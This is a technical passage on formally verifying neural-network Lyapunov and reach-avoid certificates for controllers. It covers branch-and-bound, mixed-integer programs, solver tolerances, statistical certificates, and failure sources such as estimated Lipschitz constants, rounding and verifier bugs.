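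For smooth functions, halving a cell's width typically halves the error of an interval bound or a global Lipschitz bound. It divides the error of a local gradient bound by about four, provided the slope bounds are tight, because slopes vary less within a smaller cell. Linear relaxation also improves by about a factor of four, since a smooth curve is closer to a straight line on a shorter interval. If the cell contains a ReLU kink, the improvement for local gradient bounds and linear relaxation can drop to a factor of two.

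To keep the error below the margin m, w must shrink in proportion to m at the first rate, but only in proportion to √m at the second. In d dimensions, the number of equal cells then grows like 1/mᵈ at the first rate and like 1/m^(d/2) at the second. The second rate can require fewer cells than the worst-case count for a flat slack function, because that count applies only to checks with one global L.

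### Branch-and-bound

Few verifiers could choose the right cells in advance. Branch-and-bound finds them by repeating three steps:

1. Compute a lower bound on the slack over each cell, and look for a point with a low slack, which gives an upper bound on the minimum.
2. If the slack at some point is zero or negative, stop and return that point as a counterexample. Discard every cell whose lower bound is positive.
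3. Split the remaining cells and go back to step 1. If none remain, the inequality holds everywhere.

This procedure resembles the adaptive point checks of the earlier sections, but the lower bound can come from any of the four methods. As before, if the bounds become exact as the cells shrink, a positive margin guarantees that the procedure ends.

A verifier can also split on the state of a ReLU unit, as the exact methods for Lipschitz constants do. On the example cell, interval bounds still leave parts undecided after two rounds of halving. If we instead split the cell along the line 4x₁ = x₂, where the first unit switches, N is linear on each side and has minimum 1.05 on both. But the number of on-off patterns can again be very large.

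*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses nonlinear optimisation to find the upper bound, which other verifiers often get from a simple gradient search. It writes the input of each ReLU unit as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero. The unit's output is then exactly p, so any solution corresponds to a real input of the network. The optimiser searches for a low value under these constraints, and the on-off pattern it finds helps to choose the next split. In tests on image classifiers, this method gave much tighter upper bounds than gradient search. Li and colleagues did not test it on controllers.

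### Mixed-integer programs for systems that move in steps

A mixed-integer linear program optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It can represent a ReLU unit exactly. If the input z lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ < 0 < u, then the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ua,  y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0.

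Bounds on each cell suit Lyapunov conditions in discrete time, because the decrease V(x) − V(x⁺) contains no gradient. If the controller and V are ReLU networks, only the system's equations need approximation. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) encloses those equations between linear lower and upper bounds on each cell. The program then searches for a state x and a next state within the bounds for which V does not fall enough. If no such pair exists, the condition holds on that cell.

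A solution isn't necessarily a real counterexample, because its next state may differ from the one the system would reach. Wu and colleagues therefore recompute the decrease with the true equations. If the condition then holds, they split that part of the region and compute tighter bounds.

The limits ℓ and u must also be valid. A limit that is too tight would exclude states the network can produce, and the solver could then miss a violation. No fixed large number is safe for every network, since multiplying V by a constant greater than 1 gives another Lyapunov function with larger values. Wu and colleagues compute the limits by interval bound propagation.

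Their method trained and verified controllers in about 8 seconds on average for a pendulum, within 1.6 hours for a cart balancing a pole (four state variables), and in about 13 hours for a planar drone (six state variables). All of these runs succeeded, but the proven set of starting states for the drone had an average volume of only 0.011, inside a checked region of volume 64.

Much of the speed came from calling the exact solver less often. The program first trains on violations it finds by gradient descent, and calls the solver only after rounds of this training. When the solver was the only source of counterexamples, the pendulum task took more than 300 seconds, and a path-tracking task succeeded in only 10 per cent of runs.

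### Solvers with a tolerance

Many neural Lyapunov methods for continuous time use dReal, a solver that accepts sines, exponentials and other nonlinear functions. It can't decide every such inequality exactly, so the user chooses a tolerance δ. Asked whether g(x) ≤ 0 anywhere in a bounded region, it gives one of two answers:

- there is no such point, which proves that g is positive throughout the region; or
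- there is a point with g(x) ≤ δ.

The solver must give the second answer if the minimum of g is zero or less, and the first if the minimum is above δ. If the minimum is between 0 and δ, it may give either answer, so it may return a spurious counterexample, a point where the condition holds. On the example cell, the slack N − 1 has minimum 0.05, so with δ = 0.1 the solver may return (0.175, 0.7), even though N is 1.05 there.

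The tolerance δ doesn't make an accepted certificate false, but it can produce spurious counterexamples, and Kong and colleagues note that these increase the number of training rounds. A smaller δ helps only if the margin is positive, so users leave out a small region around the rest state, as in a grid check. With δ = 0.001, the pendulum's decrease is below the tolerance at all distances less than 0.032 from upright rest.

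### Linear relaxation for Lyapunov functions

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) compares dReal with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound. The continuous-time decrease condition multiplies the gradient of V by the system's velocity. Existing verifiers had no tight bounds for such gradients, so the paper adds linear relaxations for the derivatives of tanh and the sigmoid.

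| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 seconds |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 25 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | no result | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, one level of V | 6 | not reported | 58 hours |

With two state variables, linear relaxation is between 30 and 10,000 times faster, but with four, its running time rises from seconds to almost a day. The paper attributes this increase to the products in the decrease condition, which are hard to bound tightly with straight lines.

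For the two- and four-dimensional systems, the verifier proves that V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ inside the checked region, and that no trajectory starting with V ≤ c₂ leaves through the region's edge. Every such trajectory then reaches the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time. Violations often remain where V is near c₁ or c₂. When the verifier finds a violation, it moves c₁ or c₂ to exclude it. It keeps the parts it has already proved, because the condition now applies to a smaller set.

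The six-dimensional result is much weaker. The verifier checked only the thin layer between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that the quadrotor can't leave the set V ≤ 0.2 once inside, but not that it converges to a hover. For the wider region, and for two other systems with six state variables, the evidence is that a strong gradient search found no violation. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the same search still found violations, so the evidence there is that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

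### Supermartingale certificates in continuous time

Systems that move continuously under noise need their own conditions, because a step-by-step simulation can behave differently. Neustroev and colleagues compare a discrete system that loses half its value at each step with a continuous one that decays at rate ½. Ignoring noise, the first decays like exp(−0.69t) and the second like exp(−0.5t). Noise can also change the growth rate. Solutions of ẋ = x grow at rate 1, but adding noise proportional to x can reduce the growth rate of a typical trajectory to ½.

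Their certificate proves that a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states, and that it then stays in the target, each with at least a stated probability. It uses four levels of V. Two of them, one for the starting states and one for the unsafe states, give a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target safely, as in the earlier reach-avoid conditions. Two lower levels inside the target likewise give a lower bound on the probability of staying there. If these two levels are 0.04 and 0.8, the probability of staying is at least 1 − 0.04/0.8, or 95 per cent.

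Neustroev and colleagues train V on sampled states, then verify it on cells using interval bound propagation. But training on samples doesn't favour networks with tight interval bounds, so the verifier may need very many cells.

### Training on the bounds

Kong and colleagues put the interval bounds into the training loss. For each cell and each condition that applies to it, the loss includes the amount by which the computed bound misses its target. If N must be at least 1 on the example cell, the interval bound of 0.7 adds 0.3 to the loss. Every term is computed from bounds over a whole cell rather than from single states, so when the loss reaches zero, every condition holds on every cell and the certificate is valid without a separate verification step.

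The computed bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve them. In the example, the bound is 0.35 times the second unit's output weight, so raising that weight from 2 to about 2.86 raises the bound to 1. Training can raise a bound by changing V itself or by finding weights that make the interval calculation tighter. For the decrease condition, the method writes out the first and second derivatives of V as another network and passes each cell through that network.

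The program periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass by a clear margin. It can train a controller at the same time, because the controller affects only the decrease condition. Kong and colleagues compared their method with that of Neustroev and colleagues, after removing the part of the latter's code that deals with staying in the target. Every certificate proves a probability of at least 95 per cent, and the figures are averages over five runs.

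| System | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 129 seconds, 49,306 cells | 423 seconds, 9,227 cells |
| Linear system with noise, 2 variables | 54 seconds, 92,911 cells | 14 seconds, 607 cells |
| The same, 3 variables | out of memory | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| The same, 4 variables | not run | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| The same, 5 variables | not run | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

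Training on the bounds reduces the number of cells by a factor of 5 for the pendulum and 153 for the linear system. It doesn't always save time, since the pendulum took more than three times as long.

The five-dimensional system is also fairly easy, because its average motion is linear and a given controller already steers it towards the origin. When the program had to train the controller as well, the largest examples had three state variables. It took 3.9 hours on a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system and 23 hours on a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight. I would judge what the method can handle by these examples, because they are harder tests than adding a dimension to the linear system.

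### Leaving a small set of states unproved

In ten dimensions, even ten cells per side would make ten billion cells. Kong and colleagues offer a second method that samples states at random instead of dividing the region into cells. They train V in the ordinary way, then fix all its layers except the last. V and its expected rate of change are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy every condition at every sampled state. The program maximizes the proven probability of success.

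Let k be the number of weights in the last layer, including the constant term. With

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + k)/ε

independent samples, the following holds with confidence at least 1 − δ: a new state drawn in the same way violates some condition with probability at most ε. Here δ is the permitted risk of an unlucky sample, not a solver's tolerance. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula. The number of weights does, because the program chose them to fit these particular samples.

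For the ten-dimensional version of the linear system, a million samples took 94 seconds. Kong and colleagues report ε = 0.00013 with δ = 10⁻⁹. The formula above gives 0.00017 for their 65 weights, and an exact binomial calculation gives approximately the reported value. In every case they tried, the network still violated some condition at a sampled state after ordinary training, until the linear program adjusted its last layer.

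The confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ means that at most one draw of the samples in a billion would produce a certificate whose violations have a probability above ε. It does not mean that the controlled system is safe with probability 1 − 10⁻⁹. The reported 99.9994 per cent chance of reaching the goal safely follows only if the conditions also hold in the part that the samples left unproved.

As in the satellite example, that part can be wide even when its volume is tiny. The sampling method draws 70 per cent of the states from outside the starting, goal and unsafe sets, so ε = 0.00013 permits violations in about 0.019 per cent of the volume outside those sets. In ten dimensions, a cube with that share of the region's volume is 42 per cent as wide as the region. The region here is 200 units wide, so the cube would be about 85 units wide, compared with 50 for the goal.

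The method is still useful because it runs in seconds on problems where cell bounds fail entirely, rejects candidates that ordinary training accepts, and bounds the share of violating states. For a system with ten state variables, the realistic alternative may be simulation with no stated guarantee. A user who can tolerate a small unproved set, or who has another safeguard such as an emergency stop, may reasonably prefer the statistical result. But it is a poor basis for a worst-case claim, because a single violating state breaks the proof.

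### Extreme value theory and the extreme value theorem

Some statistical methods try to estimate the worst case using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in random samples are distributed. The theory can estimate a maximum that the samples have not reached, but only under assumptions about how they were drawn. Despite the similar name, it is different from the extreme value theorem, a result in analysis that proves only that the extreme values exist.

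Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, use both. The theorem guarantees that the rate of change of a Lyapunov function V has a maximum on a compact set that excludes a neighbourhood of the rest state. If this maximum is negative, V falls throughout the set. To estimate the maximum, the program runs many random uphill searches with added noise, groups them into blocks and keeps the highest final value from each block. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper endpoint to these values, and accepts the certificate if an upper confidence limit for the endpoint is negative and the fit passes a statistical test.

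The method assumes that the searches have run long enough to represent a particular distribution over the whole set. It also assumes that the maximum occurs at one or a few isolated points, not on a plateau. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge that a finite run can't in general confirm the first assumption, and call the result a conditional statistical certificate. The second assumption may fail for neural certificates, because training can leave the slack nearly flat over a wide area.

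The estimate is also more sensitive to fitting errors in high dimensions. For an ordinary smooth maximum in d dimensions, the shape parameter should in theory be −2/d, which puts the endpoint d/2 scale units above the fitted distribution's location parameter. For d = 500, the shape parameter is −0.004 and the distance is 250 units. A fitted value of −0.008 would halve that distance.

Zanotta and colleagues applied the statistical method to a polynomial Lyapunov function for a Van der Pol oscillator. It certified 83 per cent of the true region of attraction at 99 per cent confidence, while an exact algebraic method had certified 95 per cent using the same function. The statistical method also accepted a certificate for a system with 500 state variables in under ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99 per cent, while the best exact method in the comparison handled at most 20. But the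 large system was linear, so ordinary matrix calculations could have found and checked a quadratic Lyapunov function for it. The test therefore shows that the method runs quickly in 500 dimensions, but not how reliable its estimate would be for a nonlinear system of that size.

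## What can make a passed check wrong?

The grid lemma is proven, so a passed check can lead to a false conclusion only if one of the lemma's assumptions fails. The value used for L may be too small, the slack function may be discontinuous, the computer may round in the wrong direction, or the machine's behavior may not match its equations. Even a correct check covers only the states in K, and a trajectory can leave K.

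### A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples

The notch function from the first section equals 1 at all 1,001 sample points in [0, 1] but dips to −1 between the first two. Its slope is zero at every sample point. An engineer who uses the largest sampled slope as L therefore gets L = 0, although the true Lipschitz constant is 5,000. The threshold Lr is then also 0, and a false inequality passes the check.

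A statistical estimate can improve on the largest sampled slope, but it is still not a bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known such estimate, a robustness score for image classifiers called CLEVER. CLEVER computes the gradient of the slack g at 1,024 random points around an image x and keeps the largest norm. It does this 500 times and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 resulting values. The fitted upper end serves as L, and g(x)/L estimates the radius within which no change to the image alters its class.

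Experiments in the same paper show that this radius can be too large. For the classifier Inception-v3, an attack changed the class with a perturbation smaller than the estimated radius on up to 25 per cent of the images. For two other large classifiers, this happened on at most 4 per cent. Weng and colleagues point out that these perturbations were only slightly smaller than the estimated radius, but any such case means the radius is not a guarantee.

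*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) constructs a case in which CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. The construction rounds the network's input to a fine staircase and replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp, so that the function stays Lipschitz. Suppose there is one input and the ramps fill a hundred-millionth of its range. The slope on a ramp is then 100 million, but CLEVER's 512,000 samples all miss the ramps about 99.5 per cent of the time. When they all miss, CLEVER estimates L as zero however sensitive the network is, so its estimate is not a guaranteed bound.

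In reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) computes the gradient as if the staircase were not there. With this method, adding input rounding to a classifier lowered its average score from 0.142 to 0.102 for one choice of target class, so the rounding no longer made the classifier look more robust. The method works if the user knows about the staircase, but the score is still an estimate.

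Their paper also contains a rigorous formula for twice-differentiable functions. If the gradient at x has length b and the second derivatives have norm at most a nearby, g stays non-negative within a distance of

(−b + √(b² + 2a·g(x)))/a.

The gradient at x is easy to compute, so only a needs a proven bound. However, Weng and colleagues estimate a from samples too.

Sampled estimates are often close to the truth, which makes the exceptions hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues compared CLEVER with their proven method while training small networks with one input, and found that CLEVER's estimates were about 1 per cent too low on average. But for one network, CLEVER returned about 127 when the true constant was 2.45. This overestimate was on the safe side, but CLEVER's output doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low.

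### A railway study that certifies with estimated constants

Engineers still use estimated constants in checks that they describe as certification. Liu, Zheng and Lu (2026), in *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, study electric railways in which several substations feed the same overhead line. After a short circuit, the substations must return to a common rhythm. Liu and colleagues train a neural Lyapunov function V for the voltage angles and check its decrease on a mesh with covering radius h. At every mesh point they require

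∇V(x)·f(x) < −L_V(1 + L_f)h.

One paper reports that its method ensures the Lyapunov conditions between mesh points and certifies a system with five substations. Its theorem proves this if L_V(1 + L_f) is a valid Lipschitz bound for the left side of the inequality, but the paper doesn't establish that it is.

The estimate of the Lipschitz constant L_f is the norm of f's matrix of slopes at a single state, the equilibrium, so it can be too small if f is steeper elsewhere. For example, a sine curve has slope 0.5 at 60 degrees but 1 at 0 degrees, so an estimate made at 60 degrees is half the true constant. The estimate of L_V is the largest gradient norm of V at the mesh points, which can miss a steeper place between them.

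The formula would be wrong even with exact constants. It resembles the earlier bound for systems that move in steps, where the condition compares two values of V. Here the condition contains the gradient of V, which also changes from state to state. A valid bound is

L_V L_f + HF,

where H bounds how fast the gradient of V changes and F is the highest speed of the system. Suppose the state moves left at constant speed 1, so L_f = 0, and V′ falls from 3 to −1 within a distance of 0.001. The formula in the study gives 3, but the left side of the condition changes at a rate of 4,000.

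The problem also shows up at the equilibrium, where the velocity f is zero and so ∇V·f is zero too. With a valid Lipschitz bound, ∇V·f could not be below the threshold at a mesh point within h of the equilibrium. The study's condition applies to every mesh point, so if the mesh covers the equilibrium and every point passes, the Lipschitz constant must be too small.

Checking only the mesh points gives useful evidence, but not a proof. Liu and colleagues emulated six faults on real-time hardware, and the system recovered every time. Their program needed 39 minutes for five substations, while a method based on an SMT solver had not converged after 13 hours. But when the solver succeeds, it has also searched for violations between the mesh points, so the two methods' results aren't equivalent.

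A proven L_f would be easy to obtain for this system. The equations depend on the angles only through linear terms and cosines, and the slope of a cosine never exceeds 1, so the constants of the power network bound every entry in the matrix of slopes. H is harder because it requires a bound on the second derivatives of V over each cell. Since V uses tanh, this bound exists and interval methods can compute it.

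### The gradient of a ReLU network

With ReLU units, H does not exist, because the gradient jumps. Both theorems can then fail at once. On the square where x and y lie between −½ and ½, take

V(x, y) = x + y + ReLU(−x), with velocity (−1, x + 0.05).

The gradient of V is (0, 1) for x < 0 and (1, 1) for x > 0. At x = 0, standard software also returns (1, 1), because it sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. The decrease slack is therefore −x − 0.05 for x < 0 and 0.95 − x for x ≥ 0.

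Approaching the line from the left, the slack gets close to −0.05 but never equals it, so the slack has no minimum even though the square is compact. If we divide the square into 25 cells of half-width 0.1, an engineer might use L = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, because the slack has slope −1 in x on each half. At the centres of the five columns of cells, the slack is 0.35, 0.15, 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 from left to right. Every cell passes, yet V rises throughout the strip where x is between −0.05 and 0.

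We can fix this with a smooth activation. The softplus function ln(1 + exp(βz))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, and its slope changes at a rate of at most β/4. With β = 1,000 in the example, the slack becomes continuous with Lipschitz constant 249, so the threshold rises to 24.9 and the check correctly fails. A larger β makes the bend sharper and requires a finer grid, so softplus helps little if the designer only wants to imitate ReLU. A network trained with tanh, or with softplus and a small β, may have a much smaller Lipschitz constant.

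If a network must keep its ReLU units, the engineer can replace the software's choice of gradient at a kink with Clarke's generalised gradient, which is a set of vectors. On the line x = 0, this set contains every vector (s, 1) with s between 0 and 1, and the engineer requires V to decrease for all of them. This is sufficient because the rate of change of V along a trajectory, whenever it exists, equals the dot product of f and some vector in the set. The slack on the line becomes the worst of these cases, −0.05, and the minimum exists again.

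The new slack jumps too, so the grid lemma still does not apply. The verifier must instead bound the slack over each cell, letting s take any value from 0 to 1 if the cell touches the kink. This gives a lower bound of −0.15 for the middle cells, so they correctly fail the check.

These bounds can be loose. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network that subtracts a ReLU unit from an identical one, so its output is zero everywhere. The chain rule gives slopes from −1 to 1 at the kink, although the true slope is 0.

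### Rounding

The theorems concern real numbers, but a computer stores only finitely many digits. Near 100 million, consecutive numbers in single precision are 8 apart. Suppose a slack is the sum

(100,000,000 − 3) − 100,000,000 + 1.

Rounding can make a check accept a result with the wrong sign. For example, (100,000,000 − 3) − 100,000,000 + 1 is exactly −2, but in single precision the bracket rounds back to 100,000,000, so the computed result is +1.

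Rounding has caused large errors in programs that compute Lipschitz constants. Zhou and colleagues tested a ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden units on a box of half-width 10⁻⁷, placed where both units switch between active and inactive. The true constant is 0.3227. Three programs based on sound theory returned 0.0411, which would make a certified radius nearly eight times too large. CLEVER, which only estimates the constant by sampling, was closer at 0.2816.

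The errors may occur because the box is too small for the number format. Its centre is near (−4.8, −7.4), where consecutive single-precision numbers are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so the whole box can round to one point. The errors shrank as Zhou and colleagues enlarged the box. On a network for handwritten digits, using a box with a half-width of 0.001, the same programs gave results that were too low by less than 0.00001%.

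An attacker can deliberately look for the rare cases where rounding errors make a verifier wrong. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that an attacker who can choose the network's weights or architecture can make CROWN, a verifier based on linear relaxation, return wrong results. Jia and Rinard warn that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it accounts for rounding. The network in use also has rounding errors, which vary with the software and hardware.

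Interval arithmetic with outward rounding guards against the verifier's rounding errors. The program stores each number as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. In the sum above, the first bracket becomes the interval from 99,999,992 to 100,000,000, and the final result lies between −7 and 1. The check is then inconclusive, and the verifier can repeat the calculation with more digits. Zhou and colleagues found the correct constant this way. Their Python version took 338 milliseconds, compared with 10 or less for the three faulty programs, but a C++ version took 8.

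The deployed controller needs a separate argument. Goodfellow observes that on a digital computer every function is either constant or not Lipschitz, because its values move in jumps. We therefore apply the lemma to the ideal controller and subtract an allowance for rounding. Suppose the computed control input differs from the ideal one by at most e, the next state changes by at most 1.5 per unit of input, and L_V = 2. The slack then falls by at most 3e. If e is 10⁻⁶, that is at most 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a proven margin of 10⁻⁵ is more than enough. The allowance is usually tiny, but we still have to prove the bound e. Jia and Rinard also mention networks that use only low-precision integers, which avoid floating-point rounding.

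### Errors in the verifier's code

A programming mistake can do as much damage as rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a published program that certifies image classifiers with Lipschitz bounds. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. A bug then made the program compute Lipschitz constants that were far too small.

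On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the program reported that 98.42 per cent were correctly classified and robust. Tobler and colleagues found perturbations within the supposedly safe distance that changed the predicted class for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They also found that the program certified any output whose scores were all equal, and that rounding could make it compute a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 for networks with very small weights.

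They then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. It also replaces the power method with one that always gives an upper bound on the norm of a matrix. The proof covers the Lipschitz bounds and the final comparison.

Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain. A proof about a network in exact arithmetic doesn't by itself cover the network as it actually runs, with rounding. Their program certifies classifiers, but the same approach would suit a grid check, which is also a short calculation with a precise specification.

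### Collisions

A verifier can work perfectly and still check the wrong equations. Suppose a cart moves right at speed 1 in time steps of 0.1, and a wall at position 10 stops it immediately. Ignoring drag, a cart at 9.8999 moves to 9.9999 and keeps its speed, while a cart at 9.9001 hits the wall and its speed drops to 0. The starting states are 0.0002 apart and the next speeds differ by 1, so L_f would have to be at least 5,000. Closer starting states would require an even larger L_f, so no finite value works.

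*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows how a test that would catch any sufficiently smooth error misses such a wall. In the paper, language models write simulators that a planner uses to choose a machine's actions. A simulator passes the test if it reproduces a set of randomly sampled runs of the true system.

If the simulator and the true system both have Lipschitz bound L, their difference has bound 2L. If the error at one state is η, it must therefore exceed a tolerance ε at every state closer than (η − ε)/(2L). For η = 1, ε = 0.1 and L = 5, that distance is 0.09, so testing will detect the error if every state in the region is closer than 0.09 to a sample.

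For the cart, Aguilar Martín turns this argument into a coverage certificate. If the simulator and the true system both have Lipschitz constants of at most 5.77, the certificate rules out an error as large as the one caused by leaving out the wall in any simulator that passes. But the true system has no finite Lipschitz constant at the wall, so a simulator that leaves it out can still pass. With the wall in its farthest position, a random run hits it with probability 0.0024, and 40 runs all miss it about 91 per cent of the time. The planner then drives the cart into the wall and stays there. Only 1.9 per cent of the states and actions for which this planner uses its simulator lie in the region the certificate covers.

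The study concerns sampled tests of simulators, but a grid check has the same weakness. An engineer who derives L_f from the equations of free motion will get a finite number and may accept a certificate that does not hold at the wall.

If the wall's location is known, the engineer can divide the states by whether the next step causes a collision. The equations are smooth within each part, and the check uses that part's own bound, including on the shared edge. A soft bumper that pushes back in proportion to its compression needs no such division, because its effect is continuous and has a finite Lipschitz constant, though that constant can be very large if the bumper is stiff.

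Finding an unknown contact from data is less reliable. When the samples included a collision with a simple wall or stop, the language models in one family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For obstacles that occupied a two-dimensional region, Aguilar Martín reports no success in 156 attempts. If no sample touches the obstacle, a simulator that leaves it out fits the data as well as one that includes it.

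### Trajectories that leave the region

Even if the slack is positive on all of K, the pendulum can still leave K. Let K be the rectangle where θ is between −0.5 and 0.5 and ω is between −1 and 1. At the state (0.45, 1), which is inside K, V is falling but the tilt is growing at a rate of 1, so the pendulum leaves K after about 0.05 time units. The check did not cover the states outside K, where the motor might be too weak to bring the pendulum back.

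The usual fix is to certify only a sublevel set, the part of K where V ≤ c. A trajectory can't leave this set while V is falling, as long as c is below the minimum of V on the boundary of K. That minimum exists because the boundary is compact.

For the pendulum, the minimum of V on the boundary is 0.3125, at (0.5, −0.25) and the opposite point. If c is just below 0.3125, the certified set is an ellipse that covers about 44 per cent of the rectangle. For a neural V, the verifier can treat V − c as another slack function and check it on the boundary. This takes less computation than checking K because the boundary has one fewer dimension.

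Systems that move in steps can jump over the boundary without touching it. Let K = [−1, 1], and suppose a network equals x² on K but falls to 0 at x = 5. If the system jumps from 0.8 to 5, the network's value drops by 0.64, so the decrease condition holds even though the state has left K. The verifier must also prove that the next state lies in K for every state in the certified set. It can do this by computing, for each cell, a box that contains every possible next state from that cell.

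If random disturbances are unbounded, no bounded set can satisfy this requirement. A reach-avoid certificate can instead treat every state outside K as unsafe. V must then be at least 1/(1 − p) at every state outside K that the system can jump to, and the certificate's probability p already accounts for the chance of leaving K.
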